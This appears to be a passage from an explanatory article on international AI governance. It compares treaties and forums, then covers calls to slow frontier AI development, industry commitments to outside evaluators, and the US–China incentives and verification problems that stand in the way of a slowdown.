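| US–China incident channel | two states | nothing published so far | contact |
| Human control of military AI | two states, according to Bessent | nothing in writing | at most a common statement |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts chosen for all UN members | an annual report from its own members | none between states |
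| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | all UN members | nothing | contact |
| Security Council | 15 states, acting for all members | binding rules, if no permanent member vetoes them | contact so far, with the power to reach shared authority |
| Council of Europe convention | states that ratify it | protection of human rights, with exceptions for defence and security | binding commitment, once in force |

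The number of participants does not by itself explain which AI agreements are binding, since the US–China talks have only two participants and still require nothing. The binding agreement is the one that avoids the rivalry between the two countries. Governments have accepted legal duties on AI that mostly repeat what they already owe their own citizens, but so far none that would limit their strength against a competitor.

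### Calls for a slower pace

None of these instruments would slow the development of AI. As early as March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Thousands of people signed it, including prominent researchers, but the laboratories continued and no government imposed a moratorium.

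On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI laboratory, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed and that Elon Musk, whose company also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

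The companies committed to much less than the essay proposed. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whatever the others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Admitting evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead. Slowing down while competitors carry on would reduce it more, and each company waited for an agreement on that. Models of free-riding and races predict this behaviour from people who fear both the danger and losing, so it need not mean that they are insincere. Companies that coordinate their pace may also violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on limiting output, so they probably need a government's permission.

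Staff at AI companies have pressed for more. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that month with a warning that AI could kill everyone. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying that he found it hard to imagine people controlling systems a thousand times more capable than themselves, and that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Two months earlier, the head of Meta had seen no need for a general slowdown. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared Wang's essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027.

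The Trump administration has answered with voluntary measures. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. The accord includes some of what Amodei had asked for, but it does not limit the pace of AI development. Seven weeks later in Shenzhen, Trump promised to oppose any rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology".

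Xi has called for human control and for guarding against risks, which is compatible with developing AI at any speed. Neither president has an obvious reason to slow down first. If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would keep its lead, so the Chinese government could see the proposal as a way to keep China in second place. If the United States slowed down alone, China might overtake it. A slowdown would also be difficult to verify, because training an AI model leaves no seismic trace, as an underground nuclear test does, although data centres and their power consumption are hard to hide.

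A deal would therefore need at least a common limit, such as a level of capability that neither country's companies may pass without agreed safeguards, and a way for each side to monitor the other's data centres. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects from the dialogue could help define that limit, since governments that measure dangerous abilities differently can't agree on where to set it.
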